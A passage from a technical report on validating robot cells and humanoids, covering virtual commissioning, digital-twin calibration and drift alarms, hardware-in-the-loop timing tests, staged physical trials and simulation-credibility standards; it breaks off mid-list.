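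The developers also received a finished model of the press, so the 15% saving excludes the time needed to build one. The experiment took 2.5 hours on average, so the saving was less than half an hour, and building even a simple model could easily have taken longer. Wünsch writes that building the model is the largest cost of virtual commissioning, though a library of standard parts reduces it.

A small experiment at Ghent University had a similar result. Schamp and colleagues report 73% less real commissioning time and a 31% improvement in the requirements met beforehand. People checked the simulated behavior by eye, so the team couldn't be certain they had checked every requirement. The two experiments are good evidence that testing control software on a model leaves fewer errors for the real machine, but weaker evidence about savings on a robot cell, which is larger and takes much more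 work to model.

Cutting commissioning time shortens the whole project by a smaller percentage. Wünsch cites 1997 figures in which commissioning takes 15% to 25% of a project's duration, so even a 70% cut would shorten the project by only about 11% to 18%. Engineers can build the model while others build the machine, so the modeling needn't delay the project, but the modeling hours still cost money.

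A fair industrial comparison is difficult because a company commissions each cell only once. Wünsch adds that no two projects have the same staff, tasks and conditions. Companies also tend to simulate the projects where they expect it to be worthwhile, and Wünsch developed a method for selecting such projects. Comparing them with the rest would therefore be misleading.

A company that builds many similar cells could instead choose at random which ones to simulate. It would have to count the hours spent on modeling and training, put all the cells through the same acceptance test, and record the faults that appear later in production. For a cheaper study, the company could log every fault found on the physical cells and check whether the model could have shown it.

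### What a passed test covers

A passed test is good evidence about the sequence of steps, the robot's reach and collisions between modeled parts. With virtual controllers, the test can also give a good estimate of the robots' share of the cycle time. In the hospital-bed cell, the gripper originally had 40 mm fingers, but some parts were longer than 120 mm. Malik designed larger fingers in simulation before anyone made them.

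In the software used for the Festo study, an "attach" event links a part to a moving device, and the part follows the device until a "detach" event releases it. A part attached this way can't slip, however smooth or heavy it is, so the simulation doesn't test whether a real gripper would hold it. The software's standard proximity sensor doesn't represent any particular sensing principle, so it won't miss a shiny part, as a real optical sensor might, unless the engineer adds that fault. Models built from design drawings also give every part its ideal dimensions and often leave out cables. In the real cell, a hose can catch on the fixture, and a bracket that is 1 mm too long can jam in it.

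Safety functions are often missing too. Ganesan and Dharmaraj left safety parameters out of their study because the subject was too large. According to the Festo study, OPC DA, a common type of connection, can't carry safety signals such as those from an emergency stop or a safety door. Engineers who use it have to change the PLC program to run without its safety logic, so they test a slightly different program from the one the cell will use.

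Even a simulation that includes these signals can't establish how far the real arm travels before it stops, which depends on its load, speed and brakes. If the arm starts braking 0.1 seconds later than the model predicts, it travels 10 cm farther at 1 m/s. That could be enough to reach someone who has just stepped through a light curtain.

Wünsch cites a 1990 estimate that simulation can check about 80% of a machine's functions in advance. Engineers still have to adjust the drives and align the sensors on site, and Wünsch says they must test all necessary functions and safety mechanisms on the real machine. The 20% that simulation can't check may include many of the functions that could injure someone.

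### Why learned policies fit the method less well

Virtual commissioning works well for programmed motion because the engineer tests the same program that will run in the factory, and its inputs are easy to simulate, since many are either on or off. If the program drives the arm into a fence post in simulation, it will do the same in the cell.

A learned policy can also run unchanged in simulation, but its inputs are much harder to reproduce. It may respond to glare on a box or to the way the box shifts when touched, and a commissioning model usually includes neither. If the model attaches the box to the gripper wherever the gripper closes, a policy that misses the box might still pass. Retraining can also change the arm's path, so an earlier check of reach and collisions no longer applies.

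None of these industrial reports describes a cell run by a learned policy, and Malik's 2025 paper lists learning-based behavior as future work. The reports therefore provide no evidence that virtual commissioning can validate learned picking or a humanoid's movements.

The method should still be useful for testing the PLC program around the policy. Suppose a learned picking policy takes 4 seconds per attempt and each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success. If the PLC raises an alarm after 10 seconds, the cell stops whenever the first two attempts fail, which happens in 1% of picks. At 500 picks an hour, the rate JR Automation gives for one robot, that is five stops an hour.

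An engineer can find this problem without simulating the policy. A few lines of code can replace the policy and report "done", "failed" or nothing at realistic rates and times. The engineer can then check that the PLC handles a dropped box, a long series of retries and a policy that never responds. The rates have to come from physical trials, and the test doesn't check whether the policy moves the robot safely.

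A humanoid would need further changes to the PLC program. An interlock that lets another machine enter a space once the robot has stopped isn't enough, because a humanoid that loses power can fall into that space.

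## Calibrating a digital twin and detecting when it drifts

Before a robot cell exists, its simulated copy has to rely on drawings, data sheets and guesses. Once the real machine is running, engineers can record how it moves and calibrate the model to match. They usually treat this as an optimization problem. At each time step t they record the robot's state s, such as its joint angles and speeds, and the command a. They then look for the parameters θ that minimize

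the sum over all steps of ‖f(sₜ, aₜ; θ) − sₜ₊₁‖²

Here f is one step of the simulator, which predicts the next state from the recorded state and command. The parameters can include masses, friction, motor strength and delays.

Some simulators can calculate how the error changes with each parameter, so an algorithm can adjust the parameters in the direction that reduces it. *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025) fitted motor friction, damping and inertia this way, which reduced the average position drift between the simulated and real robot from 1.13 m to 0.16 m. Other methods try many sets of parameters in parallel and concentrate the search around the best ones. This takes more computation but works with any simulator.

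Engineers can also add a neural network to correct the simulator's remaining errors, as Fey and colleagues did for the motors of their throwing arm. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) warns that such corrections can overfit and are hard to validate outside their training data. Physical parameters can also be wrong even when they fit the data well, so engineers should test both kinds of model on motions they didn't use for fitting.

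### Why a good fit can be wrong

Suppose an engineer wants to know the strength k of a joint's motor and the friction c in the joint. When the joint turns forward, a command of u gives a net torque of k × u − c. In every recording, the command is 10 N·m and the joint accelerates as if the net torque were 7 N·m. At least two models fit perfectly:

| Model | Motor strength k | Friction c | Net torque when driving at 10 N·m | Net torque when braking at 10 N·m |
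|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong motor, high friction | 1.0 | 3 N·m | 7 N·m | 13 N·m |
| Weak motor, low friction | 0.8 | 1 N·m | 7 N·m | 9 N·m |

The models differ when the joint brakes, because friction then helps the motor. If the twin uses the first model and the second is correct, the real arm travels 44% farther than predicted before it stops.

A single braking motion would have separated the two models. More generally, if the engineer gets the friction wrong, the best-fitting motor strength is wrong by

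error in k = error in c × Σ(u × d) / Σu²

where d is 1 when the joint moves forward and −1 when it moves backward. If the joint only ever drives forward at 10 N·m, the ratio is 0.1, so a friction estimate that is 2 N·m too low makes k 0.2 too low. If the joint brakes half the time, the terms in the first sum cancel and the error disappears.

In *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026) derive the same relation for damping that grows with speed. They tested it on a simple simulated system, once with a steady push and once with alternating strong and weak pushes. Both fits were almost perfect, but the parameters fitted to the steady push were far from the true values and predicted a new motion much less accurately than those fitted to the alternating pushes.

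### Probing motions on real robots

A legged robot can have dozens of unknown parameters, so designing probing motions by hand is difficult. Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) automated the design with a method called SPI-Active, described in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*. They first fitted a model of a four-legged Unitree Go2 to recordings of ordinary movements. An optimizer then used this model to find the commands whose results should reveal most about the parameters. The robot carried out these commands with an existing walking policy, since a policy trained purely to explore might move erratically.

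On a minute of new motion, the first fit reduced the position error by 13% compared with the uncalibrated model, and the probing motions brought the reduction to 33%. The error in the robot's velocity fell by only 9%. On the real robot, policies trained with the final model had errors 42% to 63% smaller in three tasks and 27% smaller in a fourth. In an 85 cm jump, the robot missed its target distance by 3.6 cm. Training with wider randomization instead of calibration made the jumping error 75% larger.

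The benefit of probing can be much smaller. Shin and colleagues calibrated a simulator to a real Booster K1 humanoid using three sets of motions, then measured its prediction error on new motions. Calibrating with their own probing motions reduced the error by 14.4%, compared with 11.9% for ordinary walking commands and 10.0% for SPI-Active's probing motions. In simulation, their method had clearly outperformed SPI-Active on two of the three robots for which they compared parameter errors directly. The gain may be smaller on the real robot because it has effects that the simulator leaves out, whereas a simulated target differs from the model only in the parameters being fitted.

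### How closely twins match real machines

In *Digital Twin in Safety-Critical Robotics Applications*, Baidya, Das and colleagues (2022) sent the same movement commands to a Franka arm and its twin. In free motion, the positions of the gripper ends differed by an average of about 1 cm in two directions and 4 cm sideways. When the arm moved around obstacles, the sideways difference averaged 8 to 9 cm and reached about 10 cm. The 16-millisecond delay between the two arms explains little of this difference, since an arm moving at 1 m/s covers only 1.6 cm in that time. Baidya and colleagues suspect the cause is different controller gains, which calibration could correct.

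They put the error in free motion at under 5 cm and suggest a safety margin slightly larger than that. This margin would be too small when the arm is avoiding something. A margin should be based on the largest errors in the task where it is needed, not on an average over easier movements.

Karanfil, Lindmark and colleagues (2025) calibrated a digital twin of a wheel loader in *Developing a Calibrated Physics-Based Digital Twin for Construction Vehicles*. They built force sensors into the pins that hold the bucket, then adjusted the simulated soil by trial and error. This reduced the average force error from 74% to 10% and the peak-force error from 118% to 5%. With the same soil values, the peak-force error was 3% to 14% at other bucket heights and angles. Those tests are a useful check on new motions, though very different soil would probably need a new calibration.

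Katyara, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Sim2Real Gap*, compared twins of three manufacturing tasks with the real cells. They summarize the gaps as under 2% for bin-picking, about 5% for inspection and over 20% for assembly, but their measurements are less tidy:

| Task and measure | Twin | Real cell | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin-picking, repeatability | 5.5 mm | 6.8 mm | 24% |
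| Bin-picking, cycle time | 12 min 32 s | 13 min 42 s | 9% |
| Inspection time | 9 min 23 s | 11 min 13 s | 20% |
| Assembly, cycle time | 41 min 36 s | 47 min 18 s | 14% |
| Assembly, rework per batch | 0.315 units | 0.385 units | 22% |

The real cell did worse than the twin on all twelve measures in the study. A single percentage for a twin's accuracy therefore means little unless it is clear which quantity was measured and on what task.

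### What changes after calibration

A digital twin that matches its robot today may not match it next month. Gears wear, and grease thins as the robot warms up. A mechanic may fit a heavier gripper, someone may nudge a fixture, or a software update may change the controller's gains. Ma, Flanigan and Bergés (2025) point out in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Digital Twins with Context-Aware, Physics-Guided Deep Learning* that recalibrating on a fixed schedule can waste effort when nothing has changed, while recalibrating only after a trigger can miss slow changes.

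Some changes take only hours. Peng, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data-driven Joint-level Calibration of Cable-driven Surgical Robots*, studied RAVEN-II, a research robot whose motors move its joints through cables. The sensors are on the motors, so they don't register when a cable stretches. The team temporarily attached sensors to the joints and trained a small neural network to correct the robot's own readings. The error in the corrected angle of the first joint then grew over six hours:

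| Use | Error in first hour | Error in sixth hour |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.12° | 0.17° |
| Moving, no load | 0.14° | 0.55° |
| Moving, 500 g load | 0.11° | 0.86° |

Each time the robot restarts, it finds its joint limits again to reset its position readings. Five such resets increased the second joint's error from 0.26° to 0.63°. The method corrected sensor readings and was not a complete twin, but a twin that relied on those readings would have the same error.

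### Detecting slow drift

A monitor can give the twin the same commands as the robot and compare its predictions with the measurements. The simplest alarm goes off when a single difference exceeds a threshold, as in Baidya and colleagues' system. This works for a sudden change, such as a much heavier gripper, but not for slow wear.

Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, used recordings from the RAVEN II surgical robot to test a monitor that examined about 0.2 seconds of motion at a time. The monitor missed a drift of 0.8° over six hours because the drift in each window was about 8 millionths of a degree, far smaller than the normal variation of about 0.1°. The team added an hourly check that uses an external sensor.

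A cumulative-sum alarm detects slow drift by adding up small errors. After each measurement, it updates a running sum:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + error − allowance)

The allowance keeps ordinary noise from building up. Suppose a robot makes the same test movement every morning, and the monitor records the measured joint angle minus the predicted one. The errors normally scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1°. From day 6, wear adds 0.1° to each error. With an allowance of 0.05°, a made-up series might look like this:

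| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (°) | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Sum (°) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

No single error exceeds 0.20°, but the sum climbs steadily after day 5. The engineer has to decide how high it may go before the alarm sounds. For independent, normally distributed errors, a standard approximation gives these averages:

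| Alarm threshold | Measurements between false alarms | Measurements to detect the drift | Alarm in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2° | 40 | 4 | Day 8 |
| 0.3° | 120 | 6 | Day 9 |
| 0.4° | 340 | 8 | Day 11 |
| 0.5° | 940 | 10 | Day 12 |

Each step up in the threshold delays detection by about two more days but makes false alarms roughly three times rarer. By comparison, an alarm for any single error above 0.3° would give a false alarm about once in 740 measurements and take 44 measurements on average to detect this drift. To catch drift in the other direction, the engineer needs a second sum, which roughly doubles the number of false alarms.

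The right threshold also depends on how often the monitor checks. With one check a day, a threshold of 0.4° gives about one false alarm a year. Zhang and colleagues' monitor makes 15,850 decisions an hour. At the same false-alarm rate per decision, it would give about 47 false alarms an hour, and operators would soon ignore them.

The review *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) notes that alarms based on prediction error tend to come late, because the error may grow only after the system has changed. Some drift also recurs. If a gearbox is stiff every cold morning, recalibrating the twin to the morning's data would make it inaccurate once the gearbox warms up.

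An alarm doesn't identify the cause either. Ma and colleagues note that one observation can fit several underlying states, so a slow joint could again mean a weaker motor or more friction. The engineer may need to repeat the probing motions. Automatic recalibration can also hide a fault. If software refits the friction every hour, the twin will keep matching the robot as its gearbox fails, and the alarm won't go off. The monitor should also track the fitted parameters and raise an alarm when one leaves its normal range.

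### When earlier test results lapse

Earlier simulated tests can remain valid despite some drift. Engineers can find the limit by deliberately changing the twin's parameters and seeing when the test results change. *BALLAST* (2026) did something similar for an industrial plant whose safety check relied on a twin, and concluded that the model needs retraining beyond about 15% drift. If a robot passes a test only narrowly, much less drift may invalidate the result.

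What has to be repeated depends on what changed:

| Change | Results that lapse | Retesting |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the policy | Success and violation rates of the old version, simulated and physical | All simulated scenarios, then new physical trials |
| Recalibrated twin or new simulator version, same robot | Simulated results and measured sim-to-real gap | Recorded motions, then all simulated scenarios and the simulated half of each pair |
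| New gripper | Calibration of the gripper, plus grasping and collision results | New calibration, then simulated and physical trials |
| Moved fixture | Results on reach, collisions and tasks near the fixture | New position measurement, then the affected scenarios and physical trials |
| Worn joint or new controller software | Calibration and all results that depend on the robot's motion | New calibration, then simulated and physical trials |

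If only the twin has changed, the physical half of each paired trial is still valid, so the tester can rerun the simulated half and measure the new gap without using the robot. But if engineers used those trials to recalibrate the twin, they need other trials to check it. If only the policy has changed, the calibration still holds for the motions it covered, but the new policy may move the robot in ways the recordings don't include.

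Even a small change in the workspace can invalidate a result. In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility*, Sun, Van and colleagues (2026) trained policies to move an arm around an obstacle to a target. They then made three new simulated scenes by adding an obstacle, replacing the obstacle with a tall box, or moving the target. All seven earlier policies they tested failed all 100 attempts in each scene, although a scripted route showed that the tasks were possible.

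Their system uses a camera to update the positions of objects in the twin, which previews each attempt before the real arm moves. If the preview fails, the policy must be retrained and pass in the twin before the arm can continue. Retraining took about two hours in timed runs and didn't always work. With the tall box, the team's own method averaged only 17% success. The preview is a sensible way to catch a moved box, but the camera can't detect that the arm's brakes have weakened.

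### States the twin has never observed

A twin can track a robot closely for months and still be wrong about a collision. The monitor compares the two only in states the robot reaches, and in normal operation the robot doesn't hit anyone. Contact stiffness has no effect on motion through free space, so it can't be estimated from free-motion data. In the simple collision model, the peak force grows with the square root of the stiffness, so a twin whose contact stiffness is a quarter of the real value predicts half the real peak force.

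The wheel loader's simulated bucket, for example, already followed the real bucket's movements closely before Karanfil and colleagues adjusted the simulated soil, but its peak force was more than twice the measured value. Learning the simulator from data doesn't avoid the problem. In *Learning an Accurate Physics Simulator via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Tan (2021) warn that a fully learned simulator may violate the laws of physics in situations missing from its training data, so they keep physics equations in their own. But a contact equation still needs a stiffness value, which can't be measured until the robot touches something.

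## Hardware-in-the-loop tests and staged physical trials

To find out how a robot behaves in contact, someone eventually has to let it touch something. Developers can limit the damage by making their tests more realistic in steps, so that they find most faults while the consequences are still small. Take a mobile manipulator, a wheeled base with an arm, that will fetch boxes from warehouse shelves while people work nearby. Its tests might follow this order:

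| Stage | What it newly exposes |
|---|---|
| Policy in simulation | Bad choices, such as reaching for the wrong box |
| Deployed software in simulation | Wrong units, mismatched message formats, endless retries |
| Real controllers against simulated physics | Late or lost messages, missed deadlines |
| Robot on blocks, then alone in an empty cell | Reversed motors, snagged cables, a faulty emergency stop |
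| Reduced speed and force | Wheel slip, a base that rocks when the arm reaches out |
| Dummy boxes and instrumented dummies | Dropped boxes, hard contact |
| Supervised operation | Real clutter, lighting and people |
| Normal operation | Rare combinations, wear, people who no longer watch the robot |

*RoMoCo* (2025), which presents a toolbox for controlling walking robots, recommends testing a robot first in the air, then standing, then walking. Testing the deployed software doesn't require accurate physics. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses a simulator that moves each joint where the software tells it to, which is enough to test the rest of the program. The code base in *Predictive Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robot Locomotion* (2020) has more than 3,000 automated tests, many of which simulate the robot doing tasks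 such as opening a door.

### How a late message can destabilize an arm

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, which resembles virtual commissioning, the robot's real controllers sit on a bench and run against a simulator over the same kind of connection the robot uses. The simulator has to keep up with real time. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* explains that in many ordinary simulators, physics advances only after the policy returns an action, so a slow computer never makes an action late.

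Suppose the mobile manipulator's arm holds its gripper level with a box while the base drives toward the shelf. Every 20 ms, the controller reads the error in height and moves the gripper to remove 80% of it. If the reading is d cycles old, the error e changes by the rule

e(next) = e − 0.8 × (e from d cycles ago)

Starting from a steady error of 10 mm, the gripper behaves as follows:

| Age of the reading | What happens to the error |
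|---|---|
| Fresh | Shrinks to 2 mm, then 0.4 mm |
| 20 ms (one cycle) | Swings of 7.6, 5.5 and 3.8 mm, dying out |
| 40 ms (two cycles) | Swings of 15.6, 21.5 and 32.0 mm, growing |

The controller passes every simulation with fresh readings and would also pass with a constant 20 ms delay. On the real robot, the base's laser scanners share a network with the height sensor. When the base drives, the scanner data raise the delay in the height readings to 40 ms, and the arm starts to swing. A bench test with the real network can reveal this problem before any arm moves, but only if it includes the scanners' traffic. The arm would stay stable at both delays if the controller removed 50% of the error per cycle instead of 80%. Filtering the readings could make the problem worse, because filters add lag.

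*Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) recommends reporting the whole distribution of delays, because the longest ones often determine whether a system is stable, even when the average looks harmless. *CALF* (2026), which describes a tool for running the same policy code in simulation and on networked hardware, found that randomly varying delays and lost messages did more harm than a constant delay.

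Delays also differ between robots. *Booster Gym* (2025) measured the delay on a humanoid by commanding a sudden small joint movement and timing the response, then trained with random delays of 0 to 20 ms. *From Language to Locomotion* (2025) reports a delay of 18 to 30 ms for commands to the Unitree G1, mostly above that range. Large policies that work from camera images can be much slower. In simulated tests in *Homeward* (2026), the success rates of unmodified policies fell by 15 to 48 percentage points when they acted on observations 0.25 seconds old.

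### Menlo's firmware tests and other makers' practice

Menlo tests the unmodified firmware of its Asimov humanoid against a simulated body. MuJoCo supplies raw motion-sensor readings through an emulated connection, and the firmware has to estimate the robot's tilt from them, as it would on the real robot. A second emulator stands in for the motors and delays each reply by a random 0.4 to 2 ms, compared with the 0.4 ms specified in the motors' data sheet.

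Menlo says the tests catch control cycles that finish before a motor has replied, message-decoding errors under heavy traffic, and policies that fail when timing is irregular. It runs them when engineers change the code, before the robot stands up. Using a single policy, the real robot then walked forward, backward and sideways and recovered from pushes.

This account comes from the developer, Menlo, which gives no count of faults or falls and no comparison with a policy deployed without these tests. Independent studies of delay support Menlo's claim that timing matters, but they don't measure how many faults this kind of test catches. The emulated connections can't reproduce a loose connector, and the tests don't cover replies later than 2 ms.

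Other makers' public accounts are less useful on physical testing. According to NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (2026), Agility Robotics trained its humanoid Digit in NVIDIA's simulators and deployed it with two customers, the logistics company GXO and the industrial supplier Schaeffler. These deployments don't establish which physical tests Digit had to pass first.

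### Gates before the first physical trials

*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an explicit gate before real trials of a wheeled robot that drives around two obstacles to a goal. The researchers calibrated a simple two-dimensional simulator with recordings of the real robot and reproduced the arena's layout in it. They ran 250 simulated trials for each of five training methods, 50 for each of five trained versions. For each method, they then ran one validated version in ten real trials.

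The team wanted to confirm "safe and sensible behavior" before using the robot, but gave no numerical pass mark. All five methods advanced to hardware trials, where their results varied widely. The team's own method, DexDICE, reached the goal in all ten trials and never came within 0.65 m of an obstacle. Another method, which imitates demonstrations after filtering out those that look unsafe, succeeded in only six trials, hit obstacles, and spent 6.4% of the time too close to them. The initial check may have kept worse versions off the robot, but it passed a policy that collided. Ten trials without a collision are also too few to show that DexDICE is safe, since they only put its collision rate below about 26% with 95% confidence.

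Developers can also restrict what the robot may do in its first trials. *Agentic RSR* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a coding agent to write programs for robot arms. The agent developed each program in simulation in three passes: with exact object positions, with camera images only, and with random changes to the scene and the robot's movements. On the real arm, separate software checked the camera calibration and blocked any action that exceeded a limit or left a safe workspace. Of 18 tasks, ten succeeded in simulation, and eight of those also succeeded on the robot. A workspace limit could keep the mobile manipulator's arm out of the aisle, but it wouldn't prevent the gripper from crushing a box within the permitted space.

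A protective policy takes over when the robot seems to be getting into trouble. In *Protective Policy Transfer*, Yu, Liu and Turk (2020) trained one policy to walk, another to prevent falls, and a network to estimate how safe the robot is at each moment. In a new environment, the protective policy starts with full control. After each safe trial, the software lowers the safety level at which the protective policy takes over, until a trial ends in a fall. It then searches in the same way for the level at which the walking policy can resume control. The two searches cause at most two falls in total, because each stops at its first fall.

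The team tested this only on simulated robots, using a modified simulator to stand in for the real world. The limit on falls applies only during the search, so the robot can still fall later with the chosen settings. The method also assumes that the protective policy copes with the new environment better than the walking policy does. That is plausible when the protective policy only has to keep the robot standing still, but less so when a mobile manipulator has to stop while holding a heavy box over someone's feet. Allowing two failures may be acceptable when a tethered robot falls, but not when a robot collides with people.

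### When to move on and when to go back

Suppose the warehouse team will allow full speed only after showing that the mobile manipulator hits a dummy in fewer than 1% of slow runs. By the 3/n rule, this takes about 300 runs without contact. If the robot hits the dummy in run 200, engineers may change something and restart the count. If the change doesn't help and the true rate is still 1%, the robot has about a 5% chance of completing 300 clean runs, and about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. The team should therefore keep the failed attempts on record and show that each repair removed the cause of the contact.

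The number of clean runs should also limit how far the next stage goes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", which ties each stage of a vehicle's deployment to a lower bound on the probability of no failures over a limited future period. A simple calculation shows the idea. If every failure rate seems equally likely beforehand, then after n clean runs the probability that the next m are also clean is

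(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 300 clean runs, the probability that all further runs will be clean is 91% for the next 30 but 50% for the next 300. The team could therefore start with a short stage and lengthen later ones as clean runs accumulate. The published method uses more cautious assumptions than this formula.

Some apparent shortcuts don't help with rare harm. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a test that lets testers decide after every trial whether to continue, which saves up to 32% of the trials. The test establishes which of two policies is better, not whether either is safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues against basing safety decisions on extrapolating a falling failure rate, since changes to the vehicle or its surroundings change how often it fails.

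The people who want the robot to ship shouldn't be the only ones who decide whether it moves on to the next stage of testing. In *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), evaluators could end any trial that risked damage. Safety concerns ended one policy's drawer test after one of 25 planned trials and another's microwave test after nine, and the trials that never ran were scored as zero. This is reasonable for a ranking, but a harmless policy that never completes the task could also have a success rate of 0%, so testers should report safety stops separately.

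The fault should determine which earlier test stage the robot returns to. If the mobile manipulator's arm swings because messages arrive late, the team can return to bench tests. If the robot hits a dummy too hard, the team should return to reduced-speed trials. A retrained policy should start again in simulation. An unexplained contact is a good reason to halt physical trials until engineers can reproduce it.

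### Shared test sites and automated evaluation

Shared test sites need to screen policies before wider testing because strangers submit them. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch et al., 2025) first checks that a new policy uses the right input and output formats. A trained evaluator then runs it on a few tasks, ready to intervene. Evaluators at seven universities receive the policy only after these checks. They choose their own tasks and run two policies in turn without knowing which is which. The resulting ranking was closer to that of an exhaustive test than the ranking from a conventional evaluation on fixed tasks was.

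These checks are meant to protect the robots, and the scores measure skill and preference. All the policies run on remote computers. The team found the added delay negligible for tasks in which nothing else moves, but it might matter for a mobile manipulator in a busy aisle.

*RoboColosseum* has since extended this approach to 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes and factories. No system succeeded in more than 13% of trials in any task category. In a separate track, policies trained on demonstrations of each task did much better on some robots, but their rankings agreed only weakly between robots. A good result on a fixed arm is therefore weak evidence of how the same policy would perform on a mobile manipulator.

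*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) removed most of the human work from physical trials. One model judges whether a small arm has succeeded, and a separate policy puts the objects back. In 24 hours, the system ran about 850 trials and needed human help three times. Its success rates correlated closely with those from human-run evaluations (r = 0.942). SIMPLER, which evaluates policies in simulation, was less reliable. One policy rarely put a toy eggplant in a sink in simulation but usually did so on the real arm.

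AutoEval keeps the arm inside a fixed boundary and restarts motors that fail. Many of the 50 trials examined closely included a motor failure caused by harsh contact. The system reruns such trials and leaves them out of the success rate, though it reports how often motors had to be restarted. Excluding these trials may give a fairer measure of skill, but a safety test would have to count them. Zhou and colleagues expect mobile robots to be harder to evaluate this way, because the system would have to reset a whole room and keep the robot safe in it.

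### What the early stages leave out

A robot that stops in time at low speed may not do so at full speed. Suppose the mobile manipulator takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². It stops within 7 cm when moving at 0.25 m/s but needs 86 cm at 1.5 m/s. Slow trials can measure the reaction time, but they can't show whether the base tips or its load slides forward when it brakes hard.

Adding difficulties one at a time can also hide dangerous combinations. Liu and Thapa Magar (2026), in *When Delay Meets Drift*, ran π0.5 on simulated tabletop tasks with a delay, a shifted camera, or both. They counted a violation when the arm moved an uninvolved object more than 2 cm or pressed on something with more than 150 newtons. Each condition had 200 trials:

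| Camera | Violations without delay | Violations with 400 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| Usual position | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| Rotated by 60° | 21.5% | 58.5% |

If the two effects added up, the combined rate would be 25%. One explanation is that each uses up part of a safety margin. If the mobile manipulator passes a shelf with 10 cm to spare, a 6 cm error from either the camera or the delay is harmless, but the two together cause a collision. Tests that check the camera in an empty cell and the delay on a bench would miss this combined effect. The study covers one policy in simulation, so the size of the effect may differ on real robots.

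Supervised operation exposes the robot to the crowds and variety that staged trials lack, but the supervisor's interventions can hide harm the robot would have caused. Suppose an operator watches 2,000 runs, presses the stop button in ten of them, and nobody gets hurt. If all ten stops were unnecessary, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 0.15%. If each stop prevented an injury, the upper bound without the operator is about 0.85%. The team can narrow this range by restaging the ten situations with a dummy and letting the robot continue.

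Some uncertainty will remain when the operator leaves. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) argues that releasing a self-driving car may still be tolerable if its expected safety is acceptable and feedback from use quickly reduces the uncertainty. For the warehouse robot, this would mean starting with a few machines, recording near misses as well as injuries, and being able to stop all the machines at once. People in the aisles would still bear the risk while the company collects this feedback.

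## When standards and regulators accept simulation as evidence

Before a robot works among people, its developer may have to convince a customer, an inspector or a regulator that it was tested well enough. If some tests were simulated, the developer also has to establish the simulator's credibility, or justified trust that it is accurate enough for a stated use. Engineers who build spacecraft and medical devices have had to do this for years, and the rules on simulation in those fields seem much more detailed than those for robots.

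### Three checks on a simulator

Verification checks whether the software solves the model's equations correctly and doesn't require a robot. When an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg hits a free hand, the simple collision model predicts an impact lasting about 9 milliseconds. A simulator that computes the force only every 5 milliseconds can miss the peak, so the engineer keeps halving the time step until the peak force stops changing.

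Validation checks whether a model matches reality closely enough for its purpose. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines it in terms of the model's intended uses, so a simulator of a robot arm can be valid for predicting cycle times but not impact forces. To validate the force predictions, engineers have the real arm hit a measuring device and compare the measured forces with the simulated ones.

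Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off the prediction could be. NASA distinguishes natural variation, such as the difference between one impact and the next, from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing how stiff a gripper's padding is. More measurements can reduce only the second kind. In the simple collision model, a 20% uncertainty in stiffness makes the force uncertain by about 10%.

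### V&V 40 applied to a worker's hand

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40 in 2018 for models of medical devices. Its main idea is that the evidence for a model should be in proportion to the risk of relying on it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on this standard in its guidance *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), which Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist, explained in a webinar of the same name. The guidance has nine steps, but the logic fits into five. A robot developer could apply them to the claim that an arm never strikes a worker's hand above the permitted force:

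1. **State the question.** It should be about the real world and fairly narrow, so "Is the robot safe?" is too broad. "Never" is a problem too, because no number of trials can prove it. A better question is whether this arm, with this gripper and safety controller, can hit a free hand with more than 280 newtons or trap one with more than 140 during a listed set of tasks.
2. **State the context of use.** This describes what the model will do and what other evidence the developer will use. The simulator might replace force measurements entirely, or only help choose where to make them.
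3. **Rate the risk.** The developer rates how much the decision depends on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be.
4. **Choose the evidence.** For each kind of evidence, the developer defines levels of rigor and picks one that suits the risk. In Pathmanathan's example, the levels for a bench test are one sample, several samples, and enough samples to be statistically relevant. FDA counts a comparison as validation only if the data are independent of those used to build the model, so collisions used for calibration would count separately, as weaker support.
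5. **Judge whether the evidence is enough.** FDA recommends doing this before the work starts and again when the results are in. It also invites manufacturers to submit their plan for comments first.

NASA rates risk in a similar way, on a grid with five levels of influence and five of consequence. If a wrong decision could cause a severe injury, such as a crushed finger, the grid gives these results:

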